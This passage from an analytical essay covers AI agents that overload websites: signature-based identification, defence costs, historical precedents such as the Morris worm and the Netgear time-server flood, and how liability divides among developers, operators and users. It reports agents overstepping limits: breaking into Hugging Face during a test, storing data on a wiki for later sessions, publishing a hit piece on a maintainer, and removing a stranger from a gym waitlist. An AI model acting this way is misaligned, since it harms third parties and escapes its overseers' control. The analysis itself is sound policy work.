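*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the draft standard for the scheme, explains that a valid signature doesn't establish who runs an agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anybody authorised the request. An operator can also abandon a blocked identity and create another. Meunier and Major designed the scheme for honest operators who want sites to recognise them. Most web requests have no signature, so a missing one proves nothing.

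Checking signatures also creates a small risk. The visitor supplies the address of the published key, so a stranger can make the site's server send a request to an address they choose. Flesch's attack on the ChatGPT crawler worked the same way. Meunier and Major therefore recommend that servers limit the download's size, duration and number of redirects.

As of December 2026, companies are using the scheme, although it is not yet a standard. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, approved a working group that October, and the group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026. The draft can still change, and the current version expires in March 2027.

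OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Amazon's platform for building agents already sign their requests. Google signs only some, calls its system experimental and advises site owners to keep relying mainly on address checks. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta began signing some of Muse's requests around 12 October, but that few were signed by the end of the month. A site that refused all unsigned requests now would block many honest agents.

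A related proposal, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let operators publish a "card" stating an agent's purpose and expected request rates. Site owners could use it to plan for the traffic and to hold operators to the rates they published.

### Agents that look like customers

Some agents work inside their user's browser. In *Know Your Agent*, Loosemore (2026) warns public services and businesses that they may be unable to tell such an agent from the customer. He recommends limits on the action, whoever performs it, such as a spending cap or a fresh confirmation before anything irreversible.

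The owner of a quiet wiki could apply the same idea to edits. People had edited the German wiki so rarely that its owner could have capped the whole site at 50 edits a day without inconveniencing anyone. Checking 50 edits takes a volunteer about 25 minutes. A busy wiki couldn't do this, because agents would use up the day's allowance and lock out the regular editors.

Other agents are easy to spot but hard to block without harming customers. In a sample of Muse's traffic, 99.3% of requests came from cloud computers and similar infrastructure, not home connections. A site that blocks all cloud addresses will block Muse and turn away the people who sent it to buy something or fill in a form. A presenter at a 2025 IETF meeting called agents "guilty by association", because anti-abuse systems treat automation itself as suspicious.

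Many users also share one agent service, so blocking the service over one abusive user blocks everyone else. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare now offers its customers a "Hashed User ID", a code that lets them act against one account behind a shared agent. Even with perfect identification, a site's owner must still decide what to allow. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) compares this to knowing who is knocking without knowing whether to open the door.

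Requiring every visitor to prove its identity would also end anonymous browsing. In its April 2026 article, Cloudflare describes digital tokens that could let a browser or agent prove it had stayed within a rate limit without revealing whose it was. The tokens already in use can't do this well because if a visitor receives 100 and starts causing trouble after using one or two, nobody can cancel the rest.

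### Who pays for the defences

Defending a site takes staff time and money even when the defences work. Almost all of the GLAM-E respondents had spent more staff time on bots, and a company that hosts collections for other institutions had raised its fees by 10%. One respondent, whose site ran on Amazon's cloud, reported paying Amazon for protection against bots that also ran there.

Cloudflare argued in November 2026 that sites had planned their capacity around human limits, whereas agents work around the clock and in parallel. It also argued that blocking agents will become impractical once they make up most of the traffic. Rijo notes that Cloudflare gave no date for this and no figure for agents' current share. Cloudflare also sells alternatives to blocking, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

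A small site can get basic protection cheaply. Some content delivery networks have free plans for non-commercial sites, and Cloudflare offers even its free customers a rule that blocks known AI crawlers. It seems reasonable to expect a volunteer running a site to store copies of popular pages and turn on such a rule. These steps would handle many accidental bursts of traffic, but they would help less against thousands of different searches.

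The more demanding work is reading logs, adjusting blocks as the bots change and helping people who have been locked out. A large shop can employ someone to do this, but a volunteer with a chemistry wiki can't, and may have to choose between handing control to a company like Cloudflare and closing the site to strangers. Respondents in the GLAM-E survey were reluctant to put collections behind a login because they wanted anyone to be able to use them. A login wall also requires readers to create accounts and give up some privacy.

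Charging for access would move the cost to whoever runs the agent. In August 2026 Cloudflare announced wallets from which agents can pay for what they access. *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* (Manic, 2026) describes this as extending paid access from crawlers to any caller. Wikimedia already sells companies a reliable feed of its data, which takes some load off its ordinary pages. But agents that pass for people would pay nothing, and a museum that wants its collection to be free may not want to charge anyone.

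If operators label, sign and limit their own agents' requests, they do the work themselves, which is fairly little for a large company because one piece of code can protect every site its agents visit. Sites would still need defences against attackers and against operators who don't bother. But a small site's owner shouldn't have to work out which visitors are a large company's agents when the company could have identified them.

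## Earlier programs that flooded the internet, and who answered for them

Programs overloaded strangers' computers long before AI agents existed. The best-known case began on 2 November 1988, when Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to another across the internet.

### A worm with an override

Morris wanted to show how weak network security was, according to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal. He meant the worm to spread widely but use too little computing time for anyone to notice. So before copying itself onto a computer, the worm checked whether a copy was already there.

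Morris worried that programmers would protect their computers by making them falsely report that they already had the worm, so he made it copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that answer. But he underestimated how often the worm would check the same computer. A computer that gave that answer 700 times would receive about 100 more copies, each of which would look for other computers to check. Morris had also designed the worm to disappear when a computer shut down, which typically happened every week or two, but the copies piled up much faster than that.

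Many computers crashed or stopped responding. Morris and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Dealing with the worm cost each affected site between $200 and more than $53,000. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) puts the number of infected machines at about 6,000, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time.

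The worm's built-in limit was sensible, but Morris weakened it with an exception meant to make the worm harder to stop, and he guessed how often the exception should apply. A limit in an agent's harness could fail in the same way. If the harness let through every seventh request it should have blocked, about 700 of 5,000 such requests would still reach the website.

### What Morris had to intend

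A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against computer crime. The provision punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and so caused a loss of at least $1,000, for example by preventing others from using them. Morris argued that the government also had to prove he intended to cause that harm.

The Second Circuit disagreed. In 1984, Congress had put the word "knowingly" before both the access and the damage. When it rewrote the provision in 1986, it changed the word to "intentionally" and put it only before the access. Morris had meant to get into the computers, so he was guilty even if he never meant to crash them. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

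A Cornell commission also concluded that Morris probably had not intended the chaos, but that his design showed "reckless disregard" for the consequences. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the commission added that the programmers around him had no clear security norms or policies for reporting weaknesses. Some people blamed the companies that sold software with security holes.

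In an August 2026 blog post, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Bruce Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the same Act after its agents broke into Hugging Face. He also asked how the case differed from that of the worm, another experiment that escaped the lab.

In both cases, software broke into strangers' computers through security holes during an experiment that was not meant to harm them. The cases differ on intent to access those computers, which was the only intent the 1991 ruling required for Morris's conviction. Morris wrote the break-in methods himself and released the worm so that it would enter other people's computers. OpenAI gave its agents a hacking test but says no human directed them to attack Hugging Face. One of Schneier's readers thought this looked more like recklessness than intent. Congress has since amended the provision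 that the ruling interpreted, so the ruling doesn't settle how the law treats agents today.

People can be at fault without criminal intent. A post on the security blog WeLiveSecurity (2026) objects to blaming a "rogue agent" for the break-in and calls the incident a human failure to control the agents.

The 1988 worm crashed computers by filling them with copies of itself, so a working limit on copies would have prevented most of the crashes. Schneier on Security quotes Hugging Face as saying it recovered about 17,600 actions that its attackers took over four and a half days. That averages one every 22 seconds, so a limit on requests would have done little to protect the company.

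### Making senders slow down

In October 1986, two years before the worm, parts of the internet almost stopped working, though nobody had attacked them. The connection between two sites in Berkeley, California, about 400 yards apart, slowed from 32,000 bits per second to 40.

Computers divide data into small pieces called packets, and resend a packet if the receiver doesn't acknowledge it in time. On a busy network, many of the resent packets had only been delayed, so the duplicates added to traffic that was already too heavy. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) compares this to pouring gasoline on a fire.

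Van Jacobson and Mike Karels fixed the problem by changing the software on the sending computers. Under their rule, a computer treats a missing acknowledgement as a sign of congestion and halves its limit on packets in transit. While packets are getting through, it raises the limit by about one packet per round trip. A computer with a limit of 32 would drop to 16 after a loss and need at least 16 successful round trips to get back to 32. Jacobson's version of the rule took three lines of code.

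To test the new software, he had four pairs of computers send files over one shared link at the same time. With the old software, about 4,000 of the 11,000 packets were repeats, and one of the four transfers got less than a tenth of its fair share. With the new software, only 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats, and the transfers used the link's full capacity.

Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* explains that senders had to do this work because the internet's designers wanted it to connect many types of network, and could not assume that each could approve traffic before accepting it. Restraint at the sender later became compulsory. The IETF's *TCP Slow Start, Congestion Avoidance, Fast Retransmit, and Fast Recovery Algorithms* notes that all software for TCP, the set of rules that carries most web traffic, must include Jacobson's method, and its *TCP Congestion Control*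 forbids senders to be more aggressive than the method allows. Floyd (2000), in *Congestion Control Principles*, credits Jacobson's method with preventing the internet from collapsing again.

The changes Jacobson and Karels made to Berkeley Unix, a widely used operating system, are probably the best precedent for built-in safeguards. People who wrote programs for the system got the restraint without having to think about it.

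But the senders also benefited. In one of Jacobson's tests, a computer that started slowly and sped up as its packets got through sent useful data more than twice as fast as one that began with a burst, because it wasted no capacity resending packets. By contrast, a company whose agents limit their requests to a small website may get little in return.

Sally Floyd worried about software that would not slow down. She described a simulation in which three well-behaved transfers shared a link with a fourth sender that ignored congestion. As the fourth sender raised its rate, useful traffic on the link fell from 99% of capacity to 11%. Most of the fourth sender's packets never arrived, because they had to pass through a narrower link further on.

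She also feared an arms race in which companies would sell "faster" software that just backed off less. A web browser could already take more than its share by opening several connections to one site, so the web's technical rules advised a limit of two connections.

That limit turned out to be stricter than necessary. Clayton recalls in *The Rising Tide* that Netscape's browser opened four connections by default from 1994, and that some people considered this close to a denial-of-service attack. Site owners found they could configure their servers to cope, and opening several connections became normal. Developers who build fixed limits into agents should therefore expect to revise the numbers.

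The rules for TCP already apply to most agents, but they protect the network more than the websites. A sender slows down when packets go missing, but a server can be too busy to produce a page while the network still delivers every packet. A crawler could obey the rules on each of 5,000 connections and still take a small site down. Agents therefore need a similar safeguard that responds to the state of the website. Jacobson also pointed out that senders can't ensure fair shares of network capacity, because only the machines where traffic from many senders meets have enough information. A website is in the same position as those machines when agents from different companies visit it.

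### Koster's advice to robot writers

In 1993 Martijn Koster ran a web server that early crawlers, known as robots, often visited. Some robots swamped servers with rapid requests or fetched the same files repeatedly (GNU Wget, *Introduction to RES*). Koster's *Guidelines for Robot Writers* (1993) was addressed to the people who wrote and ran robots, and began by suggesting that they reconsider whether they needed one at all.

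Koster wanted each robot to give its name and its owner's email address with every request. He recommended fetching one page per minute instead of one per second, and thought one every five minutes was better still. A robot should keep a list of the pages it had visited and check whether different addresses led to the same machine, which he called "imperative". If a server refused several requests in a row, the robot's writer should find out why.

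OpenAI's crawler failed on both of those last points in January 2025. Following the guidance on a web page from 1993 would have prevented the problem, which supports Flesch's remark that it was an old one.

Koster's advice on speed has aged less well. One of his bad examples was a program that fetched 25 documents in under a minute, a rate that would strain hardly any website today. At one page per minute, an agent would take 40 minutes to fetch 40 pages from a site, and few users would wait that long.

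He also told robot writers to stay at their computers while a robot was running, and to suspend it when they went away for a few days, because nobody else could fix it if it upset people. This advice is harder to apply to agents, because people use them to work unattended. In 1993 the person who wrote a robot usually ran it too, but an agent may have a model developer, an agent developer, an operator and a user, and each may assume one of the others is watching. The advice still makes sense if somebody can receive complaints and stop the agent at any hour.

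Koster asked robot writers not to go around barriers site owners had put up, and described his anger at someone who had done so to prove a point. He had no way to make them comply, and *A Standard for Robot Exclusion*, which set out the robots.txt rules, describes those rules as "not enforced by anybody".

### The routers that kept asking the time

On the morning of 14 May 2003, the University of Wisconsin in Madison received a flood of requests to its public time server, a computer that gives other computers the correct time. Staff assumed it was an attack and blocked the traffic. A month later, they found that it had grown to more than 250,000 packets and 150 megabits per second, according to Dave Plonka's report for the university (2003). Before the flood, all traffic coming into the campus had peaked at about 40,000 packets per second.

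Every packet carried the same port number, 23457, whereas ordinary requests would have carried many different ones. Plonka asked staff at two other universities to trace one sender each, and both senders were Netgear home routers. He then found the port number and the time server's numerical address written into Netgear's software.

The routers' owners could not change that address. If a router got no reply, it sent another request every second until it did. Netgear had made 707,147 of these routers, so in the worst case they would send about 700,000 packets, or 426 megabits, per second. Blocking them worsened the flood, because blocked routers never got a reply and kept sending requests. The flood subsided when the university started replying again, according to *The Internet of Things Old and Unmanaged* (Plonka and Boschi, 2016).

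An Australian research agency, CSIRO, had a similar problem that year. According to Clayton, about 85,000 routers from another manufacturer contacted its time servers a few times a day. When the operators blocked them, the routers began trying twice a minute. An agent that responds to a refusal by trying other addresses could likewise send more traffic to a website whose owner blocks it.

Plonka emailed Netgear's support desk on 16 June and heard nothing for days. He then called the company's headquarters, guessed its executives' email addresses and told them that he had a full account ready to publish. The director of support called back on 19 June and confirmed a fault in the code. The support desk took 23 days to answer Plonka's email.

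Netgear formed a review team with the university and released corrected software, starting in July. But both doubted that customers would install it. A recall also seemed impractical, because few customers had registered their routers and the faulty ones seemed to work well.

To cope with the problem, the university considered either running extra time servers at three sites to answer the routers or giving up as many as 4,096 of its internet addresses, probably for as long as the routers lasted. It decided to set up the extra servers, with Netgear's cooperation.

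Netgear also gave the university $375,000 over three years. The stated purpose, quoted in Light Blue Touchpaper's *When firmware attacks! (DDoS by D-Link)*, was to improve wireless security and extend the campus network. The payment was a gift, so it set no rule about what a manufacturer owes the victim of such a flood. When D-Link routers burdened a Danish time server two years later, its operator, Poul-Henning Kamp, reported that D-Link had accused him of extortion. Clayton concluded that Netgear's gift was either too small or too little known to influence other manufacturers.

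*Embedding Globally-Routable Internet Addresses Considered Harmful* (Plonka, 2005), published by the IETF as RFC 4085, argues that consumers can't be relied on to fix such faults, so "a significant responsibility lies with the manufacturer or vendor". It advises manufacturers to switch off features that most customers don't need, especially those that send traffic without the owner asking for it. Few people, for example, needed their router to know the time. Products should also find a service by its name instead of a fixed numerical address, so that the service's operator can move it or spread the load, and owners should be able to change the setting.

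For agents, switching off unneeded features amounts to least privilege. Operators would also benefit if they could change an agent's limits without waiting for a new version. But written advice may not be enough. In 2016 Plonka and Boschi judged that the effect of RFC 4085 "seems quite low", and proposed independent testing of internet products, like the safety tests for electrical goods.

### Faults that anyone could read in the code

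Netgear's routers followed their code exactly, so an engineer who read the retry rule before they went on sale could have predicted the worst case by multiplying one request per second by the number of routers. Morris's override was also visible in his program's code, but predicting how fast the copies would build up would have required a trial or a better estimate.

Nobody could have predicted the flood on the German wiki by reading the code of OpenAI's agents, because the model chose what to do there while it was running. Investigators needed records of what the agents had done, since inspecting the code, as Plonka did to confirm the cause of the 2003 flood, would have revealed little. Koster's advice to try a robot on local servers first and estimate how the results will scale up is still useful, but an agent may behave differently on a task that its developer didn't test.

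This unpredictability is a reason to put fixed limits on agents, since a developer can cap requests to every website without knowing which ones an agent will visit. Morris could say that he had tried to predict his worm's behaviour and got a number wrong. That excuse is weaker for an agent's developer, who knows beforehand that some of the agent's behaviour is unpredictable.

Floods from agents are easier to stop when the agents run on a company's own computers. OpenAI stopped Flesch's attack for everyone by disabling a single service. Netgear could not do that with its faulty routers, and more than 3,500 of them were still sending requests to Wisconsin in April 2016, almost 13 years after the flood. An agent that a hobbyist downloads and runs at home is more like one of those routers, so its developer has more reason to get the limits right before releasing it.

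## Which party could have prevented the harm

The owners of Netgear's faulty routers could do little about the flood of 2003, because Netgear had written the retry rule into a device they could not reprogram. It is harder to say who could have prevented a flood caused by an agent. One company may train the model, another build the agent and a third run it, while a customer gives it the task that causes the flood. What each of them knew and controlled is mostly a question of fact, and it matters regardless of whether a court would make anyone pay.

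### What each party knows and controls

The table lists the parties roughly in the order they shape an agent's behaviour. One company can have several of these roles, and many incidents involve no attacker.

| Party | What it knows | What it controls | Its cheapest safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model tends to behave across many tasks | Training, and access to the model if it rents the model out | Training the model to slow down or stop when a site is struggling |
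| Agent developer | Which tools the agent has and how they can go wrong | The harness and its default settings | A limit per site, switched on by default |
| Operator | How many agents are running, and who has complained | Settings, permissions and the off switch | One limit shared by all its agents, and a working contact address |
| User | What the task is for and roughly how big it is | The instructions | Asking for less |
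| Hosting company | How much traffic leaves its machines and who rents them | The machines and their connection | Passing on complaints, and cutting off a flood in progress |
| Attacker | What the planted text or add-on is meant to do | Whether the attack happens | Not attacking |
| Receiving site | Its own capacity and its total traffic | Whom it lets in | Stored copies of pages and a basic limit per visitor |

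The party that knows about a problem often can't fix it. A model developer that rents out its model receives the agent's working text at every step, so it could in principle notice an agent visiting one site 5,000 times, but it doesn't run the tool that fetches the pages. The author of a downloadable agent can build in a limit but can't see how many copies are running.

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) describe a "many-hands problem" in which responsibility, control and knowledge lie with different people, and nobody sees the whole risk. They add that a company that buys in an agent may have a duty to manage its risks but lack the technical means to monitor or override it. The suppliers of an agent's tools can be overlooked. One example is the outside scanning service that carried agents' requests to the UN's statistics site in 2026. A cap on scans of any one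 target would have restrained every customer at once.

More parties are involved when one company's agent passes work to agents from other companies. Srinivasan (2026) argues on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog that current legal frameworks assume a single agent, and that policymakers should require records that can trace an action through the whole group. According to *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), the agent that hands out the work has formal authority but little view of how the other agents reason, and those agents lack the wider context.

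### A plane ticket to Japan

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The model developer could have made the model more reliable. The company that deployed the agent could have required approval for purchases, the user could have chosen not to let the agent buy things, and the airline could have insisted that a human confirm the booking. Each can therefore blame the others, and in the worst case the blame falls on somebody who could not reasonably have prevented the outcome.

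Shavit and colleagues want "at least one human entity" to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. The entity can be a person, a company or another legal body, but not the AI alone. They also want society to agree on basic precautions for each party, so that after an accident people can check which party failed to take them.

This would give somebody a reason to be careful, but "at least one" doesn't specify which one. Shavit and colleagues say they have no strong recommendation yet. They leave open, for example, how a model developer and a deployer should divide responsibility when the model is used in an agent its developer didn't anticipate. Their rule also fits some floods badly. If ten companies' agents each send a site a modest amount of traffic and the site fails under the total, it is hard to say any one agent caused the harm.

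*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the more basic difficulty that an autonomous agent may have no human operator, or none that anyone can find. It suggests developing ways to hold the AI itself or an associated entity, such as its owner, accountable. Holding software accountable would do little for a flooded website unless the software had money or somebody could switch it off. The hosting company can switch it off, whoever owns it. Shavit and colleagues suggest that a data-centre operator could bear some responsibility if it could have halted a serious, continuing harm. To do that, the operator would have to know roughly what its customers are running, which Shavit and colleagues warn could threaten privacy.

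Shapira and colleagues still found no established doctrine for the failures of autonomous agents when they published their experiments in February 2026.

### Control, foresight, benefit and cost

People who try to choose among the parties mostly appeal to four principles.

One factor is control, which Yao (2026) judges in *Acting with AI* by asking who chose the method that did the damage. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. He had chosen the goal but not the means, so Yao would look first to whoever built or deployed an agent that could make that commitment without a spending cap or asking for confirmation. By the same reasoning, a user who asks for the prices of 5,000 products has not chosen to have the agent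 request them all at once.

Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, who is normally responsible for his own methods. The comparison explains why the user may escape blame, but it is less helpful in deciding who should be responsible instead, because an agent, unlike a contractor, can't pay for the damage. Holding the developer or deployer responsible needs a separate justification.

Harm is foreseeable if a party could have expected it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers treating a user as the "keeper" of an agent, much as Britain's Animals Act 1971 treats the keeper of a dangerous animal. A keeper who knew of the danger would be liable for the harm. But the keeper of an agent that has never misbehaved has had no warning, so if misbehaviour is rare and random, most keepers would escape liability.

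The law professor Anat Lior replies that nobody can predict the particular mistake an agent will make, but anyone can predict that agents will sometimes go wrong. Yao accepts that somebody therefore had a duty to take care, but objects that this doesn't divide the fault among several parties. Lior's reply is stronger than usual for flooding, because programmers have known since the early 1990s that automated visitors overload websites. It is weaker for abuse that takes an unusual form.

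A third principle is that whoever benefits from an activity should bear its losses. Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of the person or organisation that deploys it. Otherwise, companies would have a reason to replace staff with software that excuses them from responsibility. They accept that some uses of agents would stop being profitable and say they are "OK with this outcome". Their examples are companies with customers, whereas a hobbyist who runs an agent out of curiosity gains much less, even though the damage to a website is the same.

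Economists ask which party can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes this test from Steven Shavell's work on accident law. Suppose the developer of a popular agent needs 24 hours to write and test a per-site limit. If 10,000 operators each spent an hour adding their own, the total would be 10,000 hours. If 2,000 small websites each spent an eight-hour day on defences, it would be 16,000. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, argues on these grounds that the developer is generally the "least cost avoider". Developers choose the design and the safeguards, and they can spread the cost over all their customers by including it in the price.

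However, the rule doesn't have to hold only one party responsible. The developer can write the limit once, but only the operator can read a complaint and promptly stop the agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that where several parties can each reduce the harm, any party spared liability may do too little to prevent it. If developers always paid for the harm, operators would have less reason to watch their agents.

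Without some such rule, developers will probably do too little as well. *Delegation Rights* (2026) models a user, an agent's provider and an online platform that share the gains from the agent's work. The provider pays the whole cost of a precaution but gets only part of the benefit from reducing risks such as congestion. If its share were one third, it would turn down a precaution that cost $40,000 and saved the three parties a total of $90,000, because it would get back only $30,000. A volunteer wiki is worse off than the platform in this model because it has no part in the bargaining.

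People also tend to blame the AI itself, which can't pay, so someone else has to absorb its share. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study with mock jurors, three participants divided the fault for a leaked manuscript the same way: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company that deployed the AI, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. If the deployer absorbs the AI's share, it bears 55% and the victim stays at 10%. If everyone absorbs it in proportion to their own fault, the victim's share rises to about 12% (10 ÷ 85). On a loss of $10,000, that would leave the victim roughly $180 worse off than if the deployer had absorbed it.

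### One company that does everything

Responsibility is easiest to assign in cases like the German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over in 2026. OpenAI trained the models, built the harness, ran the agents and gave them their tasks. It had the most control, expected the benefit and could have prevented the harm with the least effort.

OpenAI could also have foreseen the harm. Shavit and colleagues ended their discussion of monitoring with open questions, including which behaviours a monitor should look for. Their example was an agent that stores information somewhere on the internet to retrieve in a later session. Agents did this on the wiki more than two years after OpenAI's staff raised the question. This doesn't mean that anyone predicted a flood on that scale, but it's hard to call the behaviour unimaginable.

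How much blame outsiders deserve remains in dispute. Most of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud, but the published accounts don't suggest that Microsoft knew about them at the time. Flesch had, however, reported the flaw in the ChatGPT crawler to Microsoft. If someone had then used the crawler to take down a website, the attacker would have deserved most of the blame and OpenAI much of the rest. Based on a suggestion in OpenAI's own paper, Microsoft might have deserved a little too.

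The wiki's owner could perhaps have easily fixed the flaw that reportedly let the agents post, but had little reason to look for it on a site that hardly anyone still used.

Inside a company, the employee closest to a failure can end up being blamed for it. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where human operators are blamed for failures they could not have prevented. The term only partly fits the OpenAI staff who saw a warning in late June 2026 and let the test run continue, because they could have stopped it. But someone more senior had decided how much monitoring the test would get and what staff had to do after an alert.

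### A hobbyist with an open-source agent

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected it, and the agent published a blog post attacking him personally. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. The agent ran on OpenClaw, with models rented from several companies.

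According to Shambaugh's account, reprinted in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the operator switched between providers so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator had told the agent to manage its own schedule and to blog often. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack appeared.

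Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75%, that the operator ordered or approved the post at 20%, and that a human was pretending to be an AI at 5%. In each case, the operator had the best opportunity to prevent the harm or at least end it early, because nobody else could both read the blog and switch the agent off. The operator had deliberately set up the agent so that each model company saw only fragments of its activity.

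It is harder to judge whether OpenClaw's developers could have prevented the harm. OpenClaw's default personality file invites the agent to rewrite it, and Shambaugh suspects that the agent added some of the more combative lines itself. Yao discusses this case and says that a developer or deployer may bear the main responsibility if its system let an agent publish harmful claims without review. But here the deployer is the hobbyist and the developer is a group of open-source programmers who had never heard of this agent, so Yao's statement doesn't settle which of the two bears the main responsibility.

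The receiving site bore more of the responsibility in another OpenClaw case. In August 2026 an Australian named Andrew asked his agent, which ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.6, to book him into a popular gym class. The agent removed a stranger from the waiting list and then couldn't put the person back. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains that the booking software never checked whether a cancelled booking belonged to the person cancelling it. The software company could easily have added that check, which would also have stopped a spiteful human. It is fairer to expect this of a business that sells booking software than of a teacher with a chemistry wiki.

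Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* quotes Andrew, who works in the AI industry, calling the episode "a warning signal to use it responsibly". Neither Anthropic nor the maker of the software responded to requests for comment. The next person in Andrew's position will find it harder to say they were surprised, because the Australian government's cyber-security agency, ASD (2026), used the incident to repeat its advice that agents may find shortcuts or loopholes their users never approved.

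If a hobbyist's agent floods a website, the operator should answer first for leaving it unattended or ignoring complaints, and the agent's developer for shipping it without a limit. The model developer's share is the most disputed. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Lior says that the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with a share for those who host and deploy the models when their choices contribute to the harm. That is persuasive when an outrageous action originates with the model, but less so for ordinary flooding, because the company that trained the model did not write the hobbyist's page-fetching tool and would have to read its customers' data to count the visits. Axios calls the allocation "even thornier" for open models, whose developers can't cut off access once a hobbyist has downloaded one.

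### A business that switches off the limit

Suppose an agent comes with a limit of one request per second to any site, and a retailer uses it to check 50,000 prices at a small competitor. With the limit on, this takes almost 14 hours. The retailer wants the prices within an hour, so it turns the limit off. The agent then sends about 14 requests per second, and the competitor's site goes down.

Most of the responsibility moves to the retailer, which knew about the limit, removed it and gained from doing so. It could easily have prevented the harm by running the agent overnight. Herbosch argues that a user's accountability should grow with the user's ability to make informed decisions about deployment. A business that changes a setting on purpose has a great deal of that ability, while its customers, who may only have seen a page of price comparisons, have very little.

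The developer keeps some responsibility if the retailer's choice was not really informed, for example if the switch was labelled "fast mode" with no mention of other people's servers. The developer would also be at fault for setting a default so strict that nobody could work with it, since it should expect people to remove such a limit.

Yao discusses a similar switch, the "autonomous mode" in which an agent stops asking for approval. A user who knowingly turns it on may bear more of the fault, provided the choice was informed, specific and in proportion to the risk. But allowing an agent to send replies unsupervised doesn't authorize it to invent damaging claims about somebody. By the same reasoning, when a retailer lifts the limit to test its own website, the limit should stay in place for every other site. The developer could make the setting apply to one named site and expire after a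 day.

The retailer and the developer can settle between themselves who pays, but the competitor never agreed to any of this, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that such a contract does not allocate the loss to the person harmed. Even so, it seems too strict to say that the developer shouldn't offer an off switch at all, because some sites welcome heavy traffic and a determined business could write its own script in an afternoon. It would be better to require the agent to record who changed the setting and when. Yao wants the developer or deployer, whichever controls the record-keeping, to preserve such records, and would count missing ones against that party.

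### The burden on open-source authors

The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) reports that Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, defended the project by calling it unfinished and meant for "tech savvy people". He said the main security breaches came from users who had not read the guidelines.

There is a serious objection to holding people responsible for every use of the free software they publish. Someone who publishes a free tool for fetching web pages can't know whether a stranger will use it to back up a personal blog or to flood a museum's catalogue with requests. The author earns nothing from either use, has no customers over whom to spread the cost of insurance, and can't recall the copies. Anyone can also delete a safeguard from open code. If authors were held responsible for every use, many would stop publishing, and the people who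 lost a useful tool would far outnumber those who had abused it. Herbosch similarly argues that too much liability discourages developers in general from releasing tools that are imperfect but can still do a lot of good. European lawmakers seem to share some of this concern, since *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that the EU's liability rules for software exclude open-source software.

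The objection is much weaker if authors are responsible only for the defaults. An author can write a simple per-site limit once, in a few dozen lines, and a user who needs more speed can change one setting. If users don't read the guidelines, as Steinberger complains, advice about traffic there will protect few websites, whereas a default limit protects them even from users who have read nothing. Willison (2026) titled an October post "We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything".

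Volunteers have to maintain default limits and deal with complaints from people whose work the limits slow down. A limit that covers several machines takes more effort than a counter on one. Yao includes caps on tool calls among the possible safeguards, but concedes that such controls are "costly and imperfect" and asks only for those in proportion to a foreseeable risk. It seems reasonable to expect an unpaid author to provide only a documented limit that is on by default, and whoever removes it should be responsible for what follows. A company that sells a packaged version of the same agent should do more, because it earns money from each customer and can pay somebody to test what the agent does to other people's websites.

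## What a flooded third party can claim in court

Suppose a small company in California sells lamps online, and a market-research firm tells an agent to collect the price of every lamp. The agent's developer gave it no rate limit. The agent writes a program that requests pages as fast as it can and retries whenever a request fails. The program sends about 40 requests per second for 24 hours, roughly 3.5 million requests, and the shop's website stays down the whole time. The shop loses $1,000 in profit on $2,500 of missed sales and pays $1,700 for a technician and extra hosting, for a total loss of $2,700.

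The case and its numbers are imaginary, and no American court appears to have decided a real one like it. The shop could sue the research firm, the agent's developer or both. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that several defendants could be sued over one incident and then bring claims against each other, as a store that sold a faulty product might sue the manufacturer.

### Negligence and the economic loss rule

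To win a negligence claim, the shop must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. Experts expect most civil suits over runaway agents to rest on negligence, according to Independent Tribune, and more incidents would make it easier to argue that a company should have foreseen the harm. That argument is already fairly easy to make for floods because they are an old problem.

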